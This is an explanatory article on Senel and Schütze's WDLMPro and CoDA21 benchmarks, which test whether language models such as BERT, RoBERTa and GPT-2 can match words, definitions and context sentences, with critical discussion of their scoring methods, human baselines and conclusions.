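# Senel and Schütze's benchmarks of word and definition understanding in language models

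## How language models were tested for word knowledge before 2021

WDLMPro and CoDA21 are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) that test language models on the meanings of English words. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. In WDLMPro (Word Definition Language Model Probing), a model must match words with their dictionary definitions. In CoDA21 (Context Definition Alignment), it must match definitions with sentences in which the defined word is hidden.

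Lütfi Kerem Senel built both benchmarks as a doctoral student at LMU Munich, with his supervisor Hinrich Schütze. They presented the first, WDLMPro, in April 2021 at EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics, which was held online that year (Senel and Schütze, 2021, *Does She Wink or Does She Nod?*). The preprint is titled *Does He Wink or Does He Nod?* Timo Schick joined them for the second, which they presented at ACL in Dublin in May 2022 (Senel, Schick and Schütze, 2022, *CoDA21*). The first paper is sometimes wrongly dated to EACL 2024. Senel did publish at that conference, but the publication list in his dissertation shows that the 2024 paper concerns Turkic languages (Şenel, 2025, *Exploring the Frontiers of Word Understanding and Language Model Evaluation in NLP*).

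### WordNet and sister terms

Both benchmarks take their definitions from WordNet, a database of English organized by word sense. Each sense has its own entry, called a synset, which contains a set of synonyms and a short definition. A word with several meanings appears in several synsets, and the verb "run" appears in more than 40. The synsets form a hierarchy from general to specific, in which "dog" is under "canine" and every noun leads up to "entity".

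WordNet defines the verb "beckon" as "signal with the hands or nod". Related verbs include "wink" ("signal by winking"), "nod" ("express or signify by nodding") and "shrug" ("raise one's shoulders to indicate indifference or resignation"). All four fall under a more general sense, or parent, which is roughly signalling with the body. Senses that share a parent are called sister terms. They have the same general meaning but differ in detail, in this case in which part of the body moves and for what purpose.

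### How a language model scores text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The two main families of language models differ in which part of the text they can use to compute these probabilities.

An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text:

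P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A masked model learns by filling gaps. During training a program hides some of the tokens, typically 15%, and the model has to recover them using the text on both sides. What it estimates is the probability of one token given all the others:

P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ)

A masked language model gives no direct probability for a longer stretch of text. The usual workaround is to hide each token in turn and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. The product is not strictly the probability of the stretch, since each factor depends on the neighbouring tokens, but it can be used to rank candidate texts.

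Senel and his co-authors tested the same three model families in both papers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its larger version has about 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, is a version of BERT trained for longer, on more data and in larger batches. GPT-2, which OpenAI released the same year, is autoregressive and comes in four sizes. These were standard research models, but they were no longer the largest when WDLMPro came out, since GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had appeared in 2020.

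### Filling in the blank

Researchers normally fine-tuned BERT, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of a task. This produces good scores but tests prior knowledge poorly, because the model may have learned the answers, or tricks for guessing them, from the examples. Fill-in-the-blank questions avoid this problem. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks which words the model gives the highest probability there. The model is already built to do this, so the test is zero-shot, meaning it requires no extra training. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the area, traces the format to work by Taylor in 1953.

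Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues popularized the method with the LAMA (Language Model Analysis) probe in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They collected facts from databases and question sets, turned each into a sentence with one missing token, and had every model rank a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. Their main measure was precision at 1, the percentage of questions on which the top-ranked answer is correct.

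On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the larger BERT reached an average precision at 1 of 32.3% across 41 relations. A conventional system for extracting facts reached 33.8%, but it was given the Wikipedia sentences that state the facts and considerable help in identifying the names. BERT reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

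Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound, since a different wording of the question might have produced the right answer. Their examples include some near misses. When asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability but ranked Rome first. The correct answer is Florence, so BERT's answer was marked wrong.

They also worried that BERT might do well for the wrong reasons, having only learned which names tend to occur together. Schütze's group followed this up in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which inserted negations into LAMA's questions or put a misleading word in front of them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". Changes like these made BERT's accuracy drop sharply, according to the 2021 review, so a correct completion is weaker evidence of knowledge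 than it seems. The review adds that further training on suitable examples restored much of the lost accuracy.

### From facts to words

LAMA tests knowledge of facts. The first probe of word knowledge from Schütze's group was WNLaMPro (WordNet Language Model Probing), whose name is easily confused with that of its successor. *Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) started from the observation that BERT's predictions were worse for rare words than for common ones. For "A lime is a ___", BERT's top answers were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", but for "A kumquat is a ___", they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". BERT also connected a bicycle with motorcycles and bikes, but a unicycle with "structure", "unit" and "chain".

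To test this on a large scale, they used WordNet to generate questions about opposites, more general terms, and words with a common ancestor in its hierarchy. They added a fourth set of questions about the correct form of misspelled words. They classed a word as rare if it occurred fewer than 10 times in a large copy of Wikipedia, medium if it occurred 10 to 99 times, and frequent if it occurred 100 times or more. For each relation, they phrased the questions in several ways and counted only the model's best result, so that an awkward phrasing would not be mistaken for ignorance of the word.

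The table gives the results for the larger BERT as mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked correct word is first in the model's list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

| Relation asked for | Rare words | Medium | Frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.234 | 0.218 | 0.541 |
| More general term | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.462 |
| Word with a common ancestor | 0.174 | 0.210 | 0.337 |

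BERT does better on frequent words throughout. Rare words are harder partly because BERT has no single token for many of them. It splits "unicycle", for example, into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", which don't indicate the word's meaning. Schick and Schütze later gave BERT better representations of rare words, computed from their spelling and from sentences containing them, and the score for opposites of rare words rose from 0.234 to 0.529. At least some of BERT's poor performance on rare words was therefore due to how they were represented in its input rather than a lack of understanding.

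WNLaMPro leaves much of a word's meaning untested. A model gets credit for completing "samosa and ___" with "pizza" or "sandwich" because all three are kinds of dish. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model has learned how a samosa differs from a pizza.

### The same sense or a different one

Other work tested whether models can distinguish the senses of a single word. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced Word-in-Context, a test in which each question gives two sentences containing the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bed" has different meanings in "there's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed", while "window" has the same meaning in two sentences that both use it for a stretch of time. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The larger version of BERT scored 65.5% with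 a simple added rule that compared its internal representations of the two uses, and people averaged 80%.

The annotators behind the human figure were not lexicographers and saw no list of senses, so they had to guess how fine a distinction the dataset required. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados had also removed the hardest pairs, including those where the two senses of the word were sisters in WordNet. When they tested people on a sample of the removed pairs, accuracy was 57%, not far above guessing. Ordinary speakers evidently cannot reproduce some of WordNet's distinctions.

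Later work suggests that the same difficulty, knowing how finely to divide a word's senses, held the models back. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, gave open models new questions in this format, with and without a list of the candidate senses. For broad distinctions, the best model scored 89.3% without the list and 96.1% with it. For WordNet's fine distinctions, the best scores were 75.2% and 80.4%. None of these models was close to the strongest of 2026. The list also gives extra information about the word, so not all of the gain comes from knowing how finely to divide its senses. But a human check of the errors supported the same explanation, finding that many came from ambiguous labels or from a model splitting senses more finely than the annotators had.

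### Benchmarks that models had outgrown

Word-in-Context reached a wide audience as one of the tasks in SuperGLUE, and that benchmark's history explains much of the demand for harder tests around 2021. Its predecessor, GLUE, combined scores on nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single score. People scored 87.1, but by July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) responded with eight harder tasks, on which a system based on BERT scored nearly 20 points below people. People kept their lead until January 2021, about a year and a half later. *DeBERTa* reported that a single model then scored 89.9, against 89.8 for people, and that a combination of several models scored 90.3.

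Benchmark scores did not justify calling language models "superhuman", a common description that Senel and colleagues also used in making the case for CoDA21. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found that on almost every SuperGLUE task, people had answered only a small part of the test set, often 100 questions, while the systems answered all of it. The human participants' pay and instructions varied, and some of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous. The winning systems had also been fine-tuned on thousands of examples for some of the tasks.

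Word-in-Context was one of the tasks on which the leading systems still scored below humans, at 77.7% against 80%. This gap is little evidence that word meaning was a special weakness of the models, because the human figure comes from only 300 questions and has a sampling error of about 2.3 points, as large as the gap itself.

### What the two papers set out to add

Senel and Schütze had two motives for their benchmarks. The first was that the existing probes LAMA and WNLaMPro test how one word or name relates to another, while Senel and Schütze considered matching a word with its definition a more direct test of whether a model understands it. A definition also states relations between words, but it contains more of them. For example, "signal with the hands or nod" gives both the general kind of action, signalling, and the detail that separates beckoning from other signals, and WNLaMPro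 could test only the first of these. The second motive, which Senel and colleagues put first in the 2022 paper, was that existing benchmarks had become too easy for models and the field needed harder ones.

Sister terms serve both purposes because of how language models learn. The distributional hypothesis, proposed by the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, holds that words appearing in similar contexts have similar meanings. Models like BERT and GPT-2 rely heavily on this relationship because they learn about words only from their contexts. Context works well for telling "wink" from "granite", since hardly any sentence could take either word, but much less well for sister terms. "Winked", "nodded" and "shrugged" fit equally well in "Across the room, she ___ at him", and in most of the other sentences where any of them occurs. Only a few contexts distinguish them, such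 as a mention of one eye or of someone's shoulders, and the training text may contain almost none of these for a rare word.

If the wrong answers in a test were random words, a model could succeed by recognising the topic. When the wrong answers are sisters of the right one, they all share its topic, and the model can only use details of meaning to tell them apart. This makes a low score harder to interpret. A model that takes "beckon" for "wink" has understood that both are signals, and people may well get WordNet's finest distinctions wrong too.

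## The 2021 benchmark: matching words with dictionary definitions

Every question in WDLMPro comes from a group of sister terms. To build a group, Senel and Schütze took one WordNet sense as the target and collected every sense that shares a parent with it. If t < y means that the sense t falls directly under the more general sense y, the group for t is

G(t) = {x : there is a y such that t < y and x < y}

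Each group includes its target word. Senel and Schütze used only nouns and verbs and dropped groups with fewer than five members, which left 51,260 noun groups and 8,487 verb groups. The average group has about 50 members, but the largest noun group has 404 and the largest verb group has 593.

The group for "beckon" is one of the smaller ones. HyperDic, an online edition of WordNet, lists eleven verbs under the parent sense "gesture", including "beckon", "wink", "nod", "shrug", "bow", "shake" and the obscure "exsert" (to thrust or extend out). Some are very close in meaning. For example, "clap" and "applaud" both involve clapping one's hands, but only "applaud" adds a purpose.

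Senel and Schütze removed the sense labels from the words, so a model is given "beckon" without being told which meaning they intend. WordNet gives the verb three senses, which Litscape's *Definition of beckon* reprints: to signal with the hands or nod, to appear inviting, and to summon with a gesture. Only the first belongs to this group, and a model can usually infer that from the candidate definitions. But WordNet sometimes places two senses of a word under the same parent. Two definitions in the group then fit the word but only one counts as correct, so a model can be marked wrong for choosing a definition that fits.

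The other feature is that some definitions contain a form of the word they define, which makes those questions too easy. Senel and Schütze's appendix defines "wink" as "signal by winking" and "nod" as "express or signify by nodding". Anyone who recognises "winking" as a form of "wink" can match that pair without knowing what a wink is. These examples contradict Senel and Schütze's claim that no question is trivial because WordNet definitions never contain the word they define. Senel and Schütze don't report how many definitions are like this.

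### The two tasks and their scoring

Each group yields one question for each task. In W2D (word to definition), the model gets "beckon" and must pick its definition from the eleven in the group. In D2W (definition to word), it gets "signal with the hands or nod" and must pick the word.

Senel and Schütze turned both tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions. GPT-2's pattern puts the definition first and the gap last, as in "to signal with the hands or nod is the definition of ___". For BERT and RoBERTa, the gap can come earlier, as in "definition of ___ is to signal with the hands or nod". Senel and Schütze averaged these two models' scores over three patterns for nouns and two for verbs.

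For W2D, they put each definition into the pattern in turn and computed the probability of "beckon" in the gap. The model's answer is the definition that gives "beckon" the highest probability. If a word has several tokens, its score is the product of their probabilities. BERT and RoBERTa have to predict all of these tokens with the whole word hidden.

For D2W, the pattern contains one definition, and the model scores each of the eleven words in the gap. Multiplying token probabilities would put words with more tokens at a disadvantage, because each extra factor makes the product smaller. Senel and Schütze therefore used the average log probability per token for the masked models. For GPT-2, they used only the first token's probability, reasoning that the later tokens are often easy to predict from it.

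They reported precision at 1 and a rank score, which gives partial credit for near misses. If a group has L candidates and the model ranks the correct one in position k, the rank score is

RS = (L − k) / (L − 1)

If a model ranks the right definition of "beckon" second out of eleven, its rank score is (11 − 2) / (11 − 1) = 0.9, but its precision at 1 for that question is 0. Random guessing gives an average rank score of 0.5 for any group size.

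### Results

The table gives precision at 1 for the largest model of each family, and for GPT-2 medium, which is about the same size as RoBERTa-large. The fastText baseline is an older method that represents each word as a fixed vector, or list of numbers. Senel and Schütze averaged the vectors of the words in each definition, so word order made no difference, and chose the candidate closest to the target.

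| Model | W2D nouns | W2D verbs | D2W nouns | D2W verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.1 | 33.6 | 25.4 | 19.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 42.1 | 50.8 | 28.8 | 38.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 41.8 | 43.6 | 25.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-2 xl | 47.3 | 48.6 | 29.8 | 32.8 |
| fastText | 22.5 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| Random guessing | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 |

A random guess in a group of 50 is right 2% of the time, but the many small groups raise the average to about 8%. The best models were right about half the time on W2D and a third of the time on D2W, far above chance. Senel and Schütze write that the language models clearly beat both baselines, which is true for nearly all comparisons, but both sizes of BERT scored slightly below fastText on D2W for verbs.

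Senel and Schütze also suggest that GPT-2's generally higher scores might mean that models learn meanings better by predicting the next word than by filling gaps. The table gives little support for this. GPT-2 xl has more than four times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, and at similar sizes, RoBERTa-large does as well as GPT-2 medium on nouns and much better on verbs.

Senel and Schütze illustrate the errors with two examples from GPT-2 xl. For "beckon" it chose "signal by winking". For "roleplaying" it chose "acting the part of a character on stage" over "acting a particular role (as in psychotherapy)". They conclude that the model can identify beckoning as signalling and roleplaying as acting, but can't tell apart different types of each. The "roleplaying" error is forgivable, as many people would accept either definition. The "beckon" error is worse than it looks, because the word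 "winking" makes it almost obvious that the definition belongs to another verb.

These near misses are probably not typical. GPT-2 xl's average rank score on W2D for nouns was 0.81. Correct answers score 1, and 47.3% of its answers were correct, so the wrong ones must have averaged about 0.64. In a group of 50, that corresponds to ranking the right definition about 19th.

Word frequency made a large difference. Senel and Schütze sorted the nouns into the same three frequency bands as WNLaMPro and classed most long phrases as rare without counting their occurrences.

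| Model and task (nouns) | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl, W2D | 37.7 | 42.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-2 xl, D2W | 19.3 | 24.8 | 36.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, W2D | 33.2 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, D2W | 17.9 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| BERT-large, W2D | 23.6 | 29.8 | 42.0 |
| BERT-large, D2W | 12.0 | 20.1 | 33.1 |

Depth in the WordNet hierarchy also mattered. GPT-2 xl scored 62.9 on W2D for nouns three to five steps below "entity", the top of the hierarchy, but only 31.5 for those 15 to 19 steps down. The groups near the top have 110 candidates on average and the deepest have 13, so the score fell even though guessing was easier. Many of the deep entries are scientific terms or names of breeds, such as the cattle "galloway" and "hereford". These words are also rare, and Senel and Schütze did not separate the effects of depth and frequency.

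### Why D2W scores were lower

Every model did worse on D2W than on W2D. Senel and Schütze suggest that definitions carry more information than single words, which makes them easier for a model to distinguish. The scoring method points to another explanation, which they did not test. The probability of a word after a definition has two parts:

log P(word | definition) = log P(word) + log [P(word | definition) / P(word)]

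The first part reflects how common the word is, and the second reflects how much the definition raises its probability. Only the second is relevant to matching. In W2D the word stays the same while the definitions change, so the first part is equal for all candidates and cancels out. It doesn't cancel in D2W, where the candidates are different words. With "thrust or extend out" in the pattern, the definition has to raise the probability of "exsert" enough to make up for how much more common everyday verbs such as "shake" and "bow" are.

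Scoring GPT-2 on the first token alone also distorts the results. One of the paper's sample groups contains types of singing, including "a cappella singing", whose first token is "a". Since "a" is likely to follow "is the definition of" whatever the definition is, this candidate has an advantage on every D2W question in its group.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, documented the general problem on other multiple-choice tests. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. They also reversed a test of cause and effect so that the scored text stayed fixed and the context varied, the same change as going from D2W to W2D. The largest GPT-2 model improved from 69.0% to 73.0%, while the three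 smaller ones changed by about two points or less. Common answers also have an advantage in much newer models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded 51% of enciphered messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

If common words have an advantage in D2W, scores should fall most for rare targets between W2D and D2W. The frequency results weakly support this prediction. GPT-2 xl loses about half its score on rare nouns and a third on frequent ones, while BERT-large loses half and a fifth. But in percentage points, GPT-2 xl loses nearly the same amount on both, 18 on rare nouns and 17 on frequent ones. Word frequency probably explains some of the difference between the tasks, and the greater information in definitions may explain the rest. Applying Holtzman and colleagues' correction to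 D2W would show how much each contributes.

### The human test

To gauge the difficulty, Senel and Schütze had two native English speakers rank the candidates in 20 groups for each task, chosen at random from groups with at most 10 candidates. The table compares the two speakers' average results with the models' results on the same groups.

| | W2D precision at 1 | W2D rank score | D2W precision at 1 | D2W rank score |
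|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 62.5 | 0.88 | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large | 65.0 | 0.74 | 35.0 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.0 | 0.78 | 60.0 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 xl | 50.0 | 0.76 | 45.0 | 0.79 |

BERT-large had the highest precision at 1 of the eight models on W2D, and RoBERTa-base had the highest on D2W. Both scored slightly higher than the people, and Senel and Schütze call the best model's performance on each task comparable to the human average. The paper therefore shows no human advantage on this measure, although Şenel later wrote in his dissertation that the benchmark reveals a significant gap. People had the best rank score on W2D, so when their first choice was wrong, they tended to rank the correct answer closer to the top.

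BERT-large answered 13 of the 20 questions correctly, half a question more than the people's average of 62.5%, but 20 questions are too few to show which is better at the task. The standard error of a proportion p measured on N questions is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a score of 62.5% on 20 questions, this is 10.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±21 points. Having two people answer narrows the human margin somewhat, but their answers are not independent because they faced the same questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this standard formula is unreliable for small tests and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for BERT-large's score runs from 43% to 82%.

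Picking the best of eight models after seeing the results also favours the models. They averaged 53% on the W2D sample. If each model's true accuracy had been 53% and their errors had been independent, the best score would still have averaged about 69%. Models make many of the same errors, so the effect was probably smaller here, but BERT-large seems to have benefited from it. On the full benchmark, it had the lowest W2D scores of the eight, 35.1 for nouns and 33.6 for verbs. Someone choosing a model in advance would more likely have picked GPT-2 xl, which was 12.5 points behind the people on both tasks. But that gap is only two and a half questions, again well within the margin of error.

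The restriction to small groups may also have lowered the human scores. Small groups are more common deep in the hierarchy, among technical terms and breed names, so the two participants may have been tested on many words they had never seen. There is no human score for groups of ordinary size.

### Whether people should set the standard

Senel and Schütze argue that average human performance should not be the upper limit for this benchmark. They compare it to tests of factual knowledge, where nobody would want a model to know only as much as the average person.

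Vocabulary research supports Senel and Schütze on this. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, not counting inflected forms. They counted a word as known even if the person knew only that it exists. WDLMPro has almost 60,000 targets. These are senses rather than words, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many of the targets are surely unknown to most people.

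Tedeschi and colleagues point out that IBM tested its chess computer against Garry Kasparov, while language researchers tend to use a vaguely specified "human baseline". For WDLMPro, the equivalent of Kasparov would be a lexicographer. But under this higher standard, a low score shows that a model falls short of the dictionary, as most people do too.

### The claim about "purely distributional systems"

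Senel and Schütze conclude that the models' poor results can count as evidence for the limits of "purely distributional systems", which learn only from context, and for the need to add external knowledge.

The results show that these eight models lacked much of what a dictionary contains, but they are weak evidence that models can't learn it from context. Scores rose with word frequency in every model, and on W2D for nouns they rose from 38.7 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 47.3 for the largest. More training text and larger models should have helped little if learning from context were the obstacle. Schick and Schütze had also improved BERT's handling of rare words without a dictionary. The two people in the human test, who had far more than text to learn from, did no better than the best models.

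Results from later models are also evidence against the claim. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B reached up to 98% accuracy when they could explain words freely. Llama learned from text alone, though its training included feedback as well as ordinary prose. Explaining a word in context is easier than choosing between sister terms, so this result doesn't show that Llama would have solved WDLMPro.

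In 2021 the obvious way to test the claim was to try a larger model. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 xl. Senel and Schütze cite the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), but they did not test the model and give no reason. They may not have had access. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only in a private beta, which had tens of thousands of applicants and admitted very few academic researchers at first (OpenAI 2020). Holtzman and colleagues did have access, and published their results in the same month as WDLMPro. On the unreversed test of cause and effect, with plain probability scoring, the largest GPT-2 scored 69.0% and the largest GPT-3 scored 85.2%.

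CoDA21 also omits GPT-3. Senel and colleagues again tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, although OpenAI (2021) had removed the waiting list for GPT-3 four months before their preprint appeared.

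## The 2022 benchmark: matching definitions with sentences that hide the word

CoDA21 hides the word that a model always sees in WDLMPro. Each question consists of a group of definitions and an equal number of sentences with a word missing, and the task is to match every definition to the sentence its word came from. Senel and colleagues compare this to the way people work out the meaning of new words from the surrounding text while reading. Hiding the word also removes the easiest shortcut in WDLMPro, where a model could match "signal by winking" to "wink" because the definition contains a form of the word.

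### Building the groups

The groups again consist of related WordNet senses, but they are much smaller, with 5 to 10 members. Senel and colleagues set this limit partly because they had to compare every possible pairing and partly to keep the task manageable for people. In early trials, people struggled when a group contained near-duplicates such as "clementine" and "tangerine", so no group could contain both.

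To do this, they took the senses under one parent and used a language model to turn each definition into a vector, so that similar definitions had similar vectors. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the least similar definitions into groups, stopping before a group exceeded ten members or the similarity passed 0.8. They kept the largest group and ran the program again on the remaining senses, until fewer than five were left or no group could stay under the similarity limit.

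Each sense also needed a sentence, which came from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which words are labelled with their WordNet senses. If SemCor had several sentences for a sense, Senel and his co-authors used the one in which the smaller BERT gave the hidden word the highest probability. This method favours sentences that point to a specific meaning.

The benchmark has four versions. In the hard versions, the senses in a group are sister terms. In the easy versions, they share only a grandparent, so their meanings are further apart. The clean versions use only senses with at least five sentences in SemCor, while the noisy versions also include senses with as few as one, which may give little information about the word.

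| Version | Noun groups | Noun senses | Verb groups | Verb senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-hard | 106 | 740 | 102 | 711 |
| Clean-easy | 274 | 1,999 | 103 | 758 |
| Noisy-hard | 691 | 4,633 | 350 | 2,527 |
| Noisy-easy | 1,188 | 8,910 | 370 | 2,766 |

Even the largest version of CoDA21 has fewer than 12,000 senses, while WDLMPro has almost 60,000. CoDA21 excludes senses that never occur in SemCor, which probably removed most of the breed names and technical terms. It therefore tests fairly common words.

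### From sentences to scores

A language model needs something in the gap, so Senel and colleagues filled it with "bkatuhla", a made-up word for which Google returned no results. After the sentence they added the words "Definition of bkatuhla is", or "Definition of bkatuhla is to" for verbs. A query might therefore end "his horse kicking up clouds of bkatuhla. Definition of bkatuhla is". The match score is the log probability the model gives a definition as the continuation:

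S(i, j) = log P(definition i | query with sentence j)

A group of seven has 7 × 7 = 49 match scores. A program then adds up the match scores in every possible one-to-one pairing, or alignment, of the definitions with the sentences and picks the alignment with the highest total. A group of seven has 5,040 possible alignments, and a group of ten has about 3.6 million. The accuracy for a group is the share of its definitions that the chosen alignment pairs with the right sentence.

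The table shows a group from the clean-easy version, with sentences and definitions shortened. All seven senses are kinds of material.

| Hidden word | Sentence | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| dust | a horse "kicking up clouds of ___" | fine powdery material such as dry earth or pollen |
| marble | a "white ___ monument" on a grave | hard crystalline rock that takes a high polish |
| wastewater | the need for a "___ treatment system" | water mixed with waste matter |
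| feathers | a hen with "a striking abundance of ___" | light, waterproof covering of birds |
| fraction | a distillation that keeps "only a small middle ___" | separated component of a mixture |
| soil | bees that "love a fine-grained ___ that is moist" | part of the earth's surface made of humus and broken-down rock |
| cards | men who spend their Sundays "playing ___" | pieces of stiff paper for games or fortune-telling |

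GPT-2 xl's best alignment gets five of the seven right and swaps dust and soil. People can avoid this mistake by reasoning that a horse can kick up clouds only of something dry, while the bees' material is moist. Senel and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 xl has learned to associate bees with pollen, which the definition of dust mentions, and doesn't take into account that something moist can't be powdery. They did not test this, for instance by deleting "pollen" from the definition. The word "fine" may also have contributed, since it appears in both the bee sentence and the definition of dust.

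When each definition takes the sentence with its highest match score, GPT-2 xl gets four right: feathers, fraction, soil and cards. Full alignment gains marble and wastewater but loses soil. The definition of soil scored highest with the bee sentence, but full alignment gave that sentence to dust and the horse sentence to soil. Because this swap raised the total score, dust must have gained more from it than soil lost.

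### What a full alignment cancels out

In a random alignment of k definitions with k sentences, each definition has a 1/k chance of being matched with its own sentence. On average, one pair is correct whatever the group's size, so the expected accuracy is 1/k, or about 14% for a group of seven. Choosing a sentence at random for each definition, with repeats allowed, gives the same expected accuracy.

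Chance accuracy is therefore the same for both methods, but on the clean-easy version GPT-2 xl scored 0.49 with full alignment and 0.38 with separate matching. GPT-2 xl produces the same match scores either way, so the improvement comes entirely from the program that searches through the alignments. Senel and colleagues instead interpret the improvement as evidence that language models, like people, can make use of the alignment format.

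Part of the improvement may come from irrelevant influences on the scores that cancel out. Suppose each match score has three parts:

S(i, j) = M(i, j) + a(i) + b(j)

M(i, j) is how well definition i fits sentence j. The term a(i) is a bonus or penalty that definition i gets with every sentence, and b(j) is one that sentence j gives to every definition. If an alignment pairs definition i with sentence π(i), its total is

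Σ S(i, π(i)) = Σ M(i, π(i)) + Σ a(i) + Σ b(j)

Every alignment uses each definition once and each sentence once, so each of the last two sums is the same for every alignment. Only the fit affects the choice of alignment.

Language models give some definitions a higher probability than others regardless of the sentence, just as they did common words in WDLMPro's D2W task. This doesn't affect separate matching either, because each definition's score is compared only with the same definition's scores for other sentences.

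Sentence bonuses do distort separate matching. Take two definitions, A and B, which belong with sentences 1 and 2, and suppose that sentence 2 adds 5 to every score:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition A | −20 | −18 |
| Definition B | −33 | −25 |

When each definition is matched separately, both go to sentence 2. Full alignment gets both right because the correct alignment totals −45 and the wrong one −51. Some sentences in CoDA21 plausibly raise the score of every definition in this way. For example, a technical sentence about wastewater treatment probably makes any dictionary-style text more likely than a sentence about a galloping horse does.

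Real scores won't split this neatly, and alignment would help even without such bonuses, because assigning a sentence to a definition that scores highly with it rules that sentence out for the other definitions. Subtracting each sentence's average score before matching the definitions separately would show how much of the 11-point difference comes from the bonuses.

### Results

The table gives average accuracy on the clean versions. Two of the models, mpnet and MiniLM, are sentence transformers, which turn a whole text into a vector that reflects its meaning. For these and for fastText, Senel and colleagues deleted the hidden word and scored each match by the similarity between the sentence's vector and the definition's vector.

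| Model | Hard nouns | Hard verbs | Easy nouns | Easy verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| mpnet | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| MiniLM | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
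| fastText | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Random alignment | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

BERT scores not far above chance, and RoBERTa-large scores about twice chance. Even the smallest GPT-2 beats both. GPT-2 improves with size, more clearly on nouns than on verbs. Most models do better on the easy groups, though BERT-large does slightly worse. The noisy versions give similar results, with GPT-2 xl scoring 0.40 on hard nouns and 0.46 on easy ones.

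The choice of made-up word affects the scores more than one would hope. On clean-easy nouns, replacing "bkatuhla" with "opyatzel" lowered GPT-2 xl's score from 0.49 to 0.44, and using the letter "x" lowered it to 0.45. Real words lowered it further, to 0.40 for "cloud" and 0.41 for "orange", presumably because their usual meanings interfere. GPT-2 xl's lead over GPT-2 large depends on using "bkatuhla", since GPT-2 large scored higher with "opyatzel" (0.46) and "x" (0.47), although Senel and colleagues describe GPT-2's results with all three as similar. The wording of the query mattered less, with a score of 0.51 for "bkatuhla is defined as" and 0.49 for "bkatuhla is".

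### Why BERT and RoBERTa did so badly

In WDLMPro, RoBERTa-large matched GPT-2 medium on nouns and beat it on verbs, but in CoDA21, RoBERTa-large fell well behind GPT-2 small. The models are the same, so the cause is most likely the way CoDA21 scores them. Senel and colleagues concede that their setup doesn't suit masked models.

WDLMPro hid a whole word and had the model predict it, which is similar to BERT and RoBERTa's training task. CoDA21 requires the probability of an entire definition, so for masked models it uses the usual workaround of hiding one word at a time while leaving the rest of the definition visible.

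In the definition "water mixed with waste matter", hiding only "waste" leaves the model with "water mixed with ___ matter", from which it can make a good guess without the sentence. Hiding only "water" still leaves "mixed with waste matter". GPT-2 instead has to predict "water" straight after "Definition of bkatuhla is", when only the sentence can help. The sentence therefore influences GPT-2's score much more, and only that influence can separate a right pairing from a wrong one.

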